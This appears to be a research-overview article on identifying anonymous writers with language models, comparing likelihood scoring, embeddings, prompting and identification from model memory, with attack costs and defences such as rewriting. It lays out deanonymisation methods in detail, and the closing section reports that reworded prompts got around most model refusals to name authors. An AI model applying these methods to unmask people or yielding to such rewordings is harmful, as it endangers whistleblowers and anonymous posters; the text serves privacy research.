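In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, using only 643,041 tokens of that novelist's work. They stopped training every model at the same level of error, so that none would have an advantage from being better trained, then tested the models on books they had held back. They repeated this ten times with different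 random choices, and the model trained on a held-back book's author always predicted that book best.

Another test used the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The model trained on Thompson's undisputed Oz books predicted it better than the one trained on Baum's. When the models were tested on one non-Oz book by each writer, the model trained on that writer's work again predicted it better, so the result doesn't depend on Oz characters alone.

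A perfect score on whole novels is little evidence that a method would work on film reviews. Under the previous section's simple model, the true author would lead a rival by about 16 standard deviations on a 100,000-token book but by less than one on a 300-token review, so even very weak evidence per word is enough for a book. When Stropkay and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, though, the models reliably learned the author's patterns for only three of the eight novelists, compared with six when the text kept only content words and five when it kept only grammatical words.

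### When does training beat conditioning?

Nobody seems to have given both methods the same known texts and increased the amount until one became more accurate than the other. The closest comparison is a table in which Hu and colleagues list their LogProb results beside those of two trained systems based on BERT. On the IMDb62 film reviews, BertAA was 93% accurate among all 62 reviewers, while LogProb was 76% accurate among 50. However, BertAA had many known texts per reviewer and LogProb had one. Training is the better choice for someone who has hundreds of signed reviews by every candidate.

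The order reverses on blogs. LogProb was 82% accurate among ten bloggers, while the trained systems BertAA and GAN-BERT were 65% accurate among ten and 40% among twenty, respectively. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that a method without training can beat trained ones. I put less weight on it because they copied the trained systems' scores from the original papers instead of running those systems on the same bloggers. The choice of bloggers affects accuracy. When Habib and colleagues gave three chat models one sample per candidate, all three were 10 to 17 percentage points more accurate on ten random bloggers than on the ten most prolific, at their best settings.

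Training on one 465-token review would hardly work, since a model that adjusts millions of parameters to fit so little text will mostly memorise it. Conditioning avoids this by leaving the parameters unchanged. However, 162,000 tokens won't fit in many models' context windows, and extra text may stop helping a frozen model long before its window is full. Training starts to work better than conditioning somewhere between these two lengths, probably at a different point for each kind of writing.

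The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Huang, Murakami and Grieve trained a separate model for each candidate, going through that person's writing 100 times. Adding another suspect means training another model, while LogProb needs one more pass through a model the investigator already has.

### Asking a model who wrote it

Hu and colleagues computed LogProb scores, and they also showed chat models one known text from each of ten candidates and asked which candidate wrote the disputed text.

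| Model | Method | Film reviews | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | LogProb | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Asked in words | 31% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Asked in words | 69% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Asked in words | 34% | 62% |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because only the method differs between them. Accuracy drops by 48 points on reviews and 57 on blogs, far more than chance could explain with 100 trials per figure. The GPT rows are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 scored 35 points higher than the stronger GPT-4 on reviews but 15 points lower on blogs, which suggests that something other than sensitivity to style was affecting the answers.

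The wording of the question may have been the reason. Hu and colleagues took their prompts from *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), which tested four wordings. With a basic request, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right blogger out of ten 37% of the time. When the prompt told it to ignore topic and consider features such as punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings, it was right 87% of the time. On Enron emails, the same change raised accuracy from 73% to 90%.

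These tests are tiny. The blog figures correspond to 11 and 26 correct answers out of 30, so the 87% has a standard error of about six points, but a 50-point improvement is much too large to be luck. The best wording also brought GPT-4 Turbo level with LogProb's 82%, though the two results come from different blog posts. Hu and colleagues don't report which wording they used, so their table may show a weak version of the rival method. By contrast, when they added the same list of features to the LogProb prompt, its accuracy barely changed.

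### Why good probabilities can come with bad answers

A perfectly consistent predictor would do equally well whether it was asked to name the author or used to score the disputed text after each candidate's known text. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would make its probability of answering "candidate 7" proportional to the probability it gives the disputed text after candidate 7's known text. Llama 3's results show that a real model can be far from consistent in this way.

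Part of the explanation is that LogProb adds up many small differences outside the model, using ordinary arithmetic. In the Vergès case, the two candidates' scores differed by about 2% per word, too little for anyone to notice in a single word. LogProb computes a separate score after each known text, then combines several hundred of these differences. A chat model has all ten known texts in its input when it reaches the disputed one, so its predictions there reflect a mixture of ten styles, and it never produces a separate total for Ann or for Ben. To answer well, it would have to work out something equivalent internally and then turn the result into a name.

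A language model gets little practice during training at identifying who wrote a passage from samples of several people's writing. Every training document gives it practice at continuing text in the same style, but hardly any contain ten people's writing followed by a correct statement of who wrote an eleventh passage.

A model that answers in words also tends to rely on whatever is easiest to describe. Huang, Chen and Shu give the example of two film reviews by one person. Without guidance, GPT-4 decided that different people wrote them because one was about a horror film and the other about a teen comedy, and it confused which review was about which film. When told to concentrate on grammar, it said the second review differed in having no parentheses, though that review has two sets of them. It mentioned the reviewer's jokes and asides and reached the right answer only when given the long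 list of features. The explanations are convenient for an investigator, but they may be false or may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Some failures are unrelated to writing style. In Habib and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 often repeated itself or failed to follow the required format, and with one prompt 19 of its 30 answers were unusable. When they gave Mixtral a list of 15 candidates without samples, it named just a handful of them in most of its answers.

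Another problem with verification by direct question is that it leaves the cut-off to the model. Miralles-González and colleagues gave the long-list prompt to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model they also used for OSST, and its average F1 score was 30%, worse than guessing. On one fan-fiction collection it scored 33.3%, the score for giving the same answer to every pair in a balanced test if F1 is averaged over both answers. Huang, Chen and Shu had noticed that models tend to answer that two texts have different authors. This tendency may well have hidden useful information that Mistral contained about the pairs. Miralles-González and colleagues used 2,000 labelled pairs to choose the cut-off for OSST but did not do the same for the prompted model, so the 45-point gap between the two methods partly measures the benefit of a good cut-off. Another prompting method, PromptAV, reached 57%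 with the same model.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Habib and colleagues' October 2026 study tested three open models, Mixtral-8x7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one writing sample from each of ten bloggers. Qwen did best, identifying the author 43% of the time in one of the study's three groups of bloggers. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 87% on the same group, so the choice of model matters a great deal. All three open models date from 2023 or 2024 and none was built for extended reasoning, so the results don't show how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do. The study also didn't run LogProb on the same models, which would have shown whether they lacked the information or just couldn't report it.

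Better evidence comes from a related task, asking a model whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This worked badly in 2024. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on the same 860 documents, and accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about as good as specialised detectors. They also found that reasoning for longer helps a model identify who wrote a text. Among Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

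Those Reddit tests measure the model's memory of people, since it had no known texts to compare with. I therefore think a current reasoning model, given ten known texts, would probably do much better than Llama 3 did, and may match or beat LogProb. Nobody seems to have published this test. Length is no longer an obstacle, since fifty film reviews come to about 23,000 tokens, which many current models can process at once.

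A fair test would compare LogProb on an open base model with a reasoning model given the same known texts, using recent writing by people who have published little. It should also include a run with the candidates' names but no known texts, to show how many answers come from recognising the author. The two methods would still run on different models, because the strongest chat services don't report probabilities for text the user supplies.

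Training a model to attribute texts can still work better than prompting one, at least in specialised areas. *A Comparative Study of LLM Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Cross-genre Authorship Attribution* (2025) found that a model trained on Chinese song lyrics attributed them more accurately than DeepSeek, a general-purpose model, did without such training.

### Comparing texts as vectors

A style embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, that a network produces from a text. Developers usually train the network on writing by thousands of people, adjusting it so that two texts by one person get similar vectors and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. The investigator then attributes the disputed text to the candidate with the closest vector, usually by cosine similarity:

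similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the length of the vector. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The candidates themselves need no training, because the network learns from other people what tends to distinguish writers.

Miralles-González and colleagues compared OSST with several such networks, including LUAR and STAR, which three of them had developed earlier. In English fan fiction with a closed list of candidates, OSST with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 80%, STAR 69% and the better version of LUAR 59%. OSST's lead over STAR depended on the size of the language model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, OSST scored 62%, and it needed the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to beat STAR, with 74%.

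The gap was much wider in Spanish and Italian, where OSST scored 74% and 62% respectively and no embedding scored above about 35%. These embeddings are trained on labelled authors, mostly English speakers, while the language model was already trained on plenty of Spanish.

The results were much closer for verification. The table gives average F1 scores for all eleven collections, for two Reddit collections in which topic varies freely, and for the two collections with the strictest control of topic. StyEmb is an embedding intended to depend less on subject matter.

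| Method | All eleven | Free topics | Strict control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSST, 24 billion, ten anchor texts | 75% | 81% | 68% |
| OSST, 8 billion, ten anchor texts | 72% | 80% | 66% |
| OSST, 24 billion, no anchor texts | 70% | 74% | 65% |
| STAR | 70% | 80% | 59% |
| LUAR (better version) | 70% | 80% | 61% |
| StyEmb | 67% | 70% | 64% |

When topic is no longer a clue, STAR's score drops by 21 points and the best OSST version's drops by 13. StyEmb's drops by only about five, but it starts much lower. The largest model with anchor texts came first on nine of the eleven collections, and embeddings came first on the other two.

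The first version of the OSST paper made a stronger claim. It compared OSST with only one embedding, STAR, and reported that OSST consistently beat it on the hardest collections, even with the 8-billion-parameter model and no anchor texts. That result holds for STAR, but the latest version adds LUAR, StyEmb and others, and at least one of these new embeddings beats OSST in that configuration on each of the three hardest collections. Miralles-González and colleagues now describe OSST as competitive with or better than embeddings in most of their experiments, provided the language model is large enough, which fits the results well.

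### How even was the contest?

The comparison favours OSST in some ways. The embedding networks are much smaller than its 24-billion-parameter model, though Miralles-González and colleagues had no larger ones to test. OSST's anchor texts came from the same collection as the test pairs, and without them it only matched STAR and LUAR. An embedding method could also use anchors, by subtracting the disputed text's similarity to the closest anchor from its similarity to the candidate's text. Until someone tries that, it's unclear how much of OSST's five-point lead comes from the language model.

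Other differences favour the embeddings. Their developers trained them on texts labelled by author, some perhaps from the same sources as the test collections. OSST and the embeddings used the same 2,000 labelled pairs to set their thresholds, but OSST used no other labels.

Habib and colleagues' comparison is too small to support their conclusion that embeddings are the strongest approach. They used LISA, an embedding in which each of 768 numbers stands for a describable trait, such as a negative tone. Of 30 disputed posts, LISA attributed 11 correctly (37%) and the best chat model 13 (43%). They then kept only the top few candidates and compared those again on selected traits, trying several shortlist lengths and numbers of traits. The best combination got 17 right (57%). But they mention no separate texts for choosing these settings, so the 57% is the best of many attempts on the same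 30 posts. Even if they had chosen one combination in advance, the rise from 11 to 17 could easily be due to chance.

### Large numbers of candidates

Embeddings need much less computation than LogProb, and a difference in accuracy is unlikely to outweigh that advantage. The network processes each text once, and comparing two vectors takes almost no time. With 100 disputed texts and 10,000 candidates who have one known text each, an embedding needs 10,100 passes through a small network, while LogProb needs a million through a large one.

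(Hu and colleagues report that LogProb took 462 seconds in their tests while asking Llama-3-70B-Instruct took 2,066, but they ran the first on their own processors and the second through a cloud service, so the times don't measure the methods alone.)

Comparing vectors is fast, but a large search can still be inaccurate. The AuthBench benchmark of Huang, Zhang and Cardie tests 50 ways of turning texts into vectors or similar summaries, so it doesn't include LogProb. With vectors from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, a same-author pair scored higher than a different-author pair 96.8% of the time. That rate looks excellent for verification, but the search put a text by the right author in its top five only a quarter of the time. If the same rate held across the benchmark's pool of about 21,800 texts, an average of about 700 texts by other people would outscore a text by the right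 author.

It makes sense to use a fast method to produce a shortlist and a slower one to rank it. Habib and colleagues describe a system by Tan and colleagues that retrieves related documents, keeps twenty candidates and then chooses among them in a second stage. LogProb or OSST could serve as that second stage, at twenty passes per disputed text, or more if each candidate has several known texts. The AuthBench figures suggest that the shortlist would often have to be much longer than twenty, because the second stage cannot recover an author whom the first has dropped.

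## How much does it threaten anonymity in practice?

Conditioning a frozen model is a serious threat to someone in a small group of suspects whose emails or posts the attacker has. It takes little compute even for a large group, but nobody has shown that it can pick one writer out of thousands. In 2026, researchers tested two other attacks that can work without a short list of suspects. One matches the personal facts that people mention online, and the other relies on what a model learned about people's writing during training.

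### The cost of a search

With *N* candidates, *R* tokens of known writing for each and *D* tokens in the disputed text, the model has to process about *N*(*R* + *D*) tokens. If a company has 5,000 tokens of email from each of its 40 employees and wants to know which of them wrote a 300-token anonymous post, the total is 40 × 5,300 = 212,000 tokens. If the candidates are instead the 100,000 members of a forum, the total is 530 million tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to search the forum.

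Hu and colleagues report a running time that helps to convert this into hours. LogProb took 462 seconds with Llama-3-70B on eight A6000 graphics processors. They describe the test data as film reviews in the text but as blog posts in the table's caption. Film reviews is probably correct, because the 85% accuracy listed beside the time is their figure for film reviews. They don't give the number of trials. If they ran their usual 100, with ten candidates each and about 930 tokens per input, the processors handled about 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the company's ranking would take under two minutes and the forum search about three days.

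Testing a second disputed text takes much less computation. As the model processes a known text, it calculates internal values for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. These values don't depend on the later tokens, so the attacker can save them and reuse them with any disputed text. For the forum, each further 300-token text then requires processing only *N* × *D* = 30 million tokens, about one-eighteenth as many as the first text did.

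Storage then becomes the problem. For Llama-3-70B, the saved values take up about a third of a megabyte per token at the usual precision, which comes to 1.6 gigabytes per candidate and 160 terabytes for the forum. An attacker who has all the disputed texts at the start can avoid storing this much by scoring them all against one candidate, discarding that candidate's saved values, and moving on to the next.

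The paraphrases in OSST's input roughly double the processing per candidate, not counting the work of writing them.

### Getting probabilities for a text the model didn't write

Some interfaces report probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates. LogProb can't use these probabilities on their own, because the model's continuation of Ann's known text will differ from the disputed text.

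If such an interface also lists the most likely alternatives at each step, an attacker can still score the disputed text slowly, one token at a time. The attacker sends the known text followed by the first few words of the disputed text, looks up the real next token in the list, adds it to the input and repeats. A 300-token text would take 300 requests per candidate. Rare words like "spinnaker" can provide much of the evidence, but they would often be missing from the list.

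Downloading a model's weights avoids this difficulty. Hu and colleagues ran their Llama models in the open-source program vLLM. The threat from conditioning therefore depends mainly on how good the best downloadable base models are.

### Searching a large pool

For a large pool, accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because no published LogProb test has more than fifty candidates. If all 100,000 forum members start out equally likely, the true author must lead a typical member by 11.5 nats just to be as probable as all the others combined. The two candidates in the Vergès case were 6.1 nats apart. A longer disputed text could give a larger lead, but a few of the other 99,999 members will probably write very much like the author.

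An attacker can first shorten the list with a faster search. In one test with 10,000 candidates, Lermen and colleagues had a language model summarise each account, turned the summaries into vectors and looked for the closest ones. The true match was among the closest 15 about 80% of the time. Running LogProb on 15 candidates instead of the whole forum would cut the work from 530 million tokens to about 80,000, or from three days to 40 seconds.

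If LogProb then picked the right one 85% of the time, the two stages together would succeed in 68% of cases. That is probably too optimistic. A search returns the candidates who most resemble the author, and they will be harder to tell apart than the randomly chosen people in Hu and colleagues' trials. The accounts in the search test also had at least 100 comments on each side of the match, while a single anonymous post provides far less text to match.

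### Matching accounts by personal facts

Lermen and colleagues' full system adds two stages to this search. First, a language model chooses the best match from the shortlisted summaries. The system then estimates how reliable each match is, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones. The table shows the share of true matches that the system found when 90% of the matches it named were correct.

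| What the system had to match | Candidates | True matches found |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | 1,000 | 68.3% |
| The same | 89,000 | 55.2% |
| Reddit users' earlier comments with their later ones | 10,000 | 67.3% |
| Reddit users' posts in the main film forum with their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 8.5% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered the identification rate by only 13 percentage points. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate a rate of about 45% for a million candidates, though this goes well beyond their data.

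These successes come mostly from facts about people's lives. In the test on earlier and later Reddit comments, the summarising model was instructed to list lasting traits, such as a person's city, profession and hobbies, and to skip features like a sarcastic tone or a verbose style. An invented example in the paper is a paediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons and brews mead. The later stages compared only these lists, so writing style can have contributed almost nothing to the 67.3%.

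The film test fits this explanation. The system had only people's opinions of films to go on, and it identified 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Lermen and colleagues describe what people say as their system's main evidence. They suggest combining it with style in future work, but didn't measure how much style would add.

A fact-based search and a conditioned model would therefore fail on different people. If someone never mentions a job, a city or a hobby, the search has little to match, but LogProb or OSST could still pick up their habits of spelling and phrasing. The search would be more likely than the model to identify someone who writes in an ordinary style but mentions ball pythons.

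The test accounts were probably easier to match than the accounts of people trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, though Lermen and colleagues used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. The two halves of each Reddit history came from one account, whose owner had no reason to hide the connection between them.

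Lermen and colleagues also estimate how a version of the system without its final sorting stage would perform if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the pool. By naming only its most confident matches, it would still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. The evidence for this estimate is weak, because 90% precision would then allow only about one false match per million accounts with no true match, and the test included about 5,000 such accounts.

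An attacker may not need a pool of candidates. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave a model with web search an anonymised summary of each of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. They also tried it on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no official list to check against. This was their most realistic test, because Anthropic had actually tried to protect these people's identities.

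### Naming a writer from memory

In Desai and colleagues' November 2026 study, the attacker had only the disputed text and no web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of the private conference reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek is the only one of the five with downloadable weights. So this attack currently works best with commercial models, while conditioning needs a model that gives access to its probabilities.

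Knowing that a text is a conference review already narrows the possible writers to specialists in machine learning, and 3,342 people wrote the reviews in this collection. Reddit is a harder test because the model has to produce a username. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of Reddit comments overall, and its accuracy depended heavily on how active the account was in the same forum over a year.

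| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The 31% accuracy overstates the risk to a typical Reddit user. Active users wrote more of the comments, and accuracy falls to 24% when every user counts equally. Every comment had at least 200 words, and the 32 forums were mostly technical or academic. Accuracy was 79% in a forum about C++ programming and 13% in one about anthropology.

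The model's familiarity with a user is a better predictor of whether it will identify them than the user's activity is. Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate their familiarity with each username, without showing them any text. They also ran Fable 5.2 five times on every comment. It identified the right user all five times for 93% of the comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% (one of 281) of the comments by users it rated completely unknown. In a separate test at its highest reasoning setting, it identified who wrote about 8% of the comments by unknown users, so users with a low rating can still be identified.

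Fable 5.2 also identified well-known writers more often than obscure ones in fiction published after its training. It named the writer for 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and for every story by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

An attacker can also use the model's stated confidence to tell which answers to trust. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the recently published texts, and it was right on 87% of those. These answers include roughly four-fifths of all its correct ones. Someone who ran the model on thousands of anonymous posts could ignore the less confident answers and still have a long list of mostly correct names.

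Identification from memory uses both style and facts, and some of those facts are obvious clues. For example, reviewers for scientific journals sometimes cite their own papers. In a set of 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 correctly named 80% of the reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the reviews contained such a citation, so about three-quarters of the correct names came from reviews without one.

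A model that has learned someone's writing can also forge it. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. They then asked the same model who had written them. For 74 of the 166 users whom it had learned about and could identify from their real comments, the model attributed at least one forgery to the user it had imitated. Nobody checked whether human readers or a conditioned model would make the same mistake, but the result is a reason to doubt a match when someone might want to frame the person identified.

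### Who is exposed to which attack?

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning a frozen model | A list of candidates and known texts by each | Members of a small group whose writing the attacker already has |
| Matching personal facts | Many posts or a detailed text, and something to match them with | People who mention their job, home or hobbies |
| Memory | The disputed text alone | People who have published a lot under a name or username |

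Conditioning doesn't require the author to be well known. Suppose a hospital nurse who has never posted anything in public writes and leaks a memo about staffing. The nurse's writing is very unlikely to be in a model's training data, and a careful memo contains few personal facts to search for. But the hospital has years of the nurse's emails, and a log may show that only twelve people had the information. LogProb could rank those twelve in less than a minute. The ranking might well be wrong, especially if the emails and the memo differ in style, but the nurse's managers could act on it anyway.

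When a prolific blogger comments anonymously on a forum, nobody suspects them, so there is no list of candidates for conditioning to work from. But a model trained on thousands of the blogger's posts may still be able to name them, and anyone can paste a comment into a chat window and ask who wrote it. A new anonymous account offers no protection, because the identification relies on writing published elsewhere.

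The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named the writer Kelsey Piper when given the first 125 words of Piper's unpublished column. It also named Piper from a school progress report and a college application essay written fifteen years earlier. When Piper tried texts by friends who had published little, the model failed to name those friends but sometimes named other people in the same circle, including Piper. This is one person's informal experience, and a reader suggested that the model might favour Piper because Piper is known for playing this guessing game.

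If the near misses are typical, though, an attacker could use a model's memory to get the list of candidates that conditioning lacks. They could ask a commercial model for likely authors, add people close to those authors, collect a few texts by each person and rank them all with LogProb. Friends may share habits of phrasing, which would make the ranking harder. With a list this uncertain, most of the people the attacker accuses could be innocent, as in the earlier example of 1,000 suspects.

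Nobody seems to have tested conditioning and the model's memory on the same disputed texts. A comparison would need writers ranging from unknown to famous, each with a few known texts of the same kind. Judging by the results so far, memory should do far better on the famous writers and almost always fail on the unknown ones. The accuracy of conditioning should differ much less between the two groups, because the attacker supplies the evidence of each candidate's style, although the model's familiarity with a writer may also improve its accuracy.

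## Can writers or model developers prevent it?

Neither can prevent it entirely. A writer can have a language model rewrite a text before posting it, which makes several other attacks much less accurate, but nobody seems to have tested this against LogProb or OSST. Developers can train their models to refuse to name authors, but that doesn't stop an attacker who calculates probabilities with a downloaded model.

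### What rewriting removes and what it leaves

A rewriting model replaces much of the writer's wording with its own, so habits like writing "whilst" or omitting apostrophes tend to disappear. The facts and opinions stay because the writer still wants to express them, and the order of the points often stays too. In Malik and Awan's experiment, these remaining clues kept journalists with fixed subjects almost as identifiable as before.

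In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) targeted style more deliberately. They gave a small Llama model five texts by an author and had it describe the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The same model then rewrote the author's texts to suppress those traits while keeping the meaning. As attackers, the researchers used BERT-type classifiers they had trained on the authors' original writing. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores for ten bloggers and nine Google reviewers, where guessing would score roughly 10%.

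| Texts | Original | Plain paraphrase | Rewritten in a neutral style | Rewritten using the style description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 66% | 37% | 24% | 26% |
| Reviews | 77% | 29% | 23% | 21% |

Rewriting with the style description lowered the scores by 61% on blogs and 73% on reviews, but asking only for a neutral style worked about as well.

The choice of rewriting model made more difference. When Khan and colleagues used MiniCPM, another small model, F1 fell only to 49% on blogs and 48% on reviews. MiniCPM also stayed closer to the original meaning, with similarities of 0.82 and 0.89, compared with about 0.70 for Llama. Some of Llama's better protection may therefore come from losing content. In one example, a post about an article on human stupidity became a post about "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns". The conflict between protecting the writer and preserving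 the text is more extreme in an older approach, which adds random noise to the choice of words. At its strictest setting, it cut F1 on the blogs to 7% but raised the text's perplexity from 41 to 8,770, making it nearly unreadable.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests rewriting against a different attacker. The system measures features of a news article, such as word length and punctuation, and compares them with a profile of up to 500 articles by each candidate. GPT-4.1 then judges whether the author is the same. To defend against this, the system lists the features that identified the author, and a model rewrites the article to change them.

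When the system had to pick out one journalist's articles from a set in which half were by other people, its F1 score was 0.83 on the originals, 0.76 after a plain paraphrase and 0.56, close to chance, after the guided rewrite. Zhang and Zhang say that a plain paraphrase often keeps the sentence structure and overall phrasing. In a harder test with no target named in advance, the true author was among the system's top three guesses for 15.6% of the originals, 3.5% of the paraphrases and 1.2% of the guided rewrites. But the guided rewrite had an advantage because its instructions came from the same system that tried to identify the author. A different attacker might use features that those instructions didn't cover.

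Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text prevents models from naming its author from memory. They had Gemini 4 Argon revise each text twice, telling it to make the style less identifiable and preserve the meaning. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 then named the author, averaged over the two versions.

| Text | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% |
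| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting helped least with papers and stories, probably because it changes the wording but not a paper's findings or a story's plot. It also did little to hide well-known writers. For 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, the model identified the writer from 32 of the originals and, on average, 27.5 of the rewritten versions.

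Letting a model write the whole text may hide an author better. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classed 770 of the published peer reviews as AI-written. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 45% of the reviews that Pangram classed as human. The comparison wasn't controlled, because different people wrote the two groups of reviews and the prompt asked for a human author. An AI-written review may also contain fewer of the reviewer's own ideas.

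Rewriting a sensitive text with a model on one's own computer avoids sending the original to a hosted service, which often receives the user's account details too. Khan and colleagues' Llama model has 3 billion parameters, so it can run on many laptops.

### Writing in someone else's style

A writer could also have a model imitate another person, to hide their own identity or to frame that person. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested whether such imitations pass as the target's own writing. They chose one source text from each of three collections (emails, text messages and tweets) and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each of the other authors in that collection, with samples of that author's writing in the prompt. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the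 model drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best.

Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and no kind of prompt worked consistently better than the others. One older neural network, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive scores near zero. LUAR, the style embedding, was 69% more likely to reject an imitated email than a real email by another person. LambdaG made slightly more mistakes on the imitations than on real texts, but still rejected most of the imitations.

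Zeng and Nini's partial explanation is that GPT-4o's imitations used a wider range of words than the people it was imitating, who tend to repeat favourite expressions. They also point out that they tested a beginner's method of imitation. A more determined imitator could train a model on the target's writing, or run a verifier on each draft and revise it until it passed. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites a study by Alperin and colleagues in which paraphrases and imitations by language models did make verification less reliable.

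An imitation that fails to pass as the target may still hide the real author. Zeng and Nini did not test whether the verifiers could link the imitations to the person who wrote the source text. An imitation that fails verification could also lead LogProb to the wrong person, because LogProb only ranks the candidates. If GPT-4o copies enough of Ben's habits to raise his score 3 nats above everyone else's, LogProb will rank Ben first, even though a verifier with a sensible threshold would reject the match.

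### Would rewriting defeat a conditioned model?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a rewriting defence against a likelihood score from a frozen, conditioned model. The studies above tested defences against trained classifiers, a system built on measured features, and chat models that gave written answers. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* reports that an earlier defence, KiP, was tested against LUAR and a style verifier from the PAN competitions. LambdaG is the closest method to a conditioned model, but it counts short word sequences, and Zeng and Nini used it on imitations rather than on texts meant only to hide their author.

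Rewriting would probably weaken OSST more than LogProb, because OSST relies mainly on the author's wording. If a model has already put the disputed text into neutral prose, the paraphrase will be nearly the same as the text, so a candidate's known text will help little. LogProb would still benefit from shared subject matter and any habits of argument that survived.

An attacker who suspects a text was rewritten can rewrite the known texts too. Suppose Ann has run a memo through a chat model, so it reads like the model's prose and no longer resembles her emails. If the attacker runs every candidate's emails through the same model, all the texts will share that style. The candidates will then differ only in what rewriting doesn't remove, such as which points a person raises and in what order.

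Khan and colleagues tried the equivalent with a trained classifier. Rewriting the reviews cut its F1 from 77% to 21%. Retraining it on rewritten texts raised its F1 to 35%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Adapting a classifier this way requires labelled examples and another round of training, while an attacker using LogProb only has to change the input.

Knowing which model did the rewriting would help the attacker. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could name the developer of 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But those texts were new stories and articles, and rewritten human prose may be harder to attribute. Exact versions are much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the correct version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. But an attacker could try several versions and see whether the same candidate ranks first each time.

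Writers could use the score to protect themselves. Someone with a draft and a few of their old texts can run a downloaded model with and without the old texts in the input, then look for the words in the draft whose probability rises most. These words tie the draft most closely to its author, so changing them should lower the conditional gain. Nobody seems to have tried this either, and an attacker using a different model or different old texts might still identify the author.

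Deleting old posts may also help, but only if the attacker hasn't copied them and no archive has kept them. It doesn't remove emails that an employer already holds. It also doesn't help against identification from memory, because deleting posts doesn't change a model already trained on them.

### Refusals and withheld probabilities

Developers can train a model to decline when someone asks who wrote a text, but at present models rarely do. Of the models Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but still on fewer than 2% of documents when the requests went through the developers' APIs.

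The same model can refuse much more often in another product. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 500 Reddit comments and simply asked which user wrote each one. Through the programming interface, it named the right user 157 times. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it did so 22 times and usually declined, most often because a wrong guess could harm someone. With the study's longer prompt, which asks for evidence and reasoning before a name, the figures rose to 181 and 145, respectively. Refusals can therefore block most correct answers to a direct question, but a more elaborate prompt gets around many of them. Zhang and Zhang similarly found that models typically rejected an open request to deanonymise an article but often agreed to compare its style with that of known authors.

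None of this applies to LogProb, because a refusal is text that a model generates, and LogProb doesn't have the model generate anything. Refusal training might disturb the model's probabilities a little, as chat training does, but LogProb still identified the right candidate most of the time with the chat versions of Llama.

A company that runs a closed model can withhold the probabilities, and several interfaces already limit which ones they return. Withholding them prevents people from using that company's model for LogProb but has no effect on models with downloadable weights. The developer of an open model could release only the chat version, which would make an attacker somewhat less accurate, but earlier base models would still be available. Many people have copies of Llama 2, for example, and Meta can't recall them.

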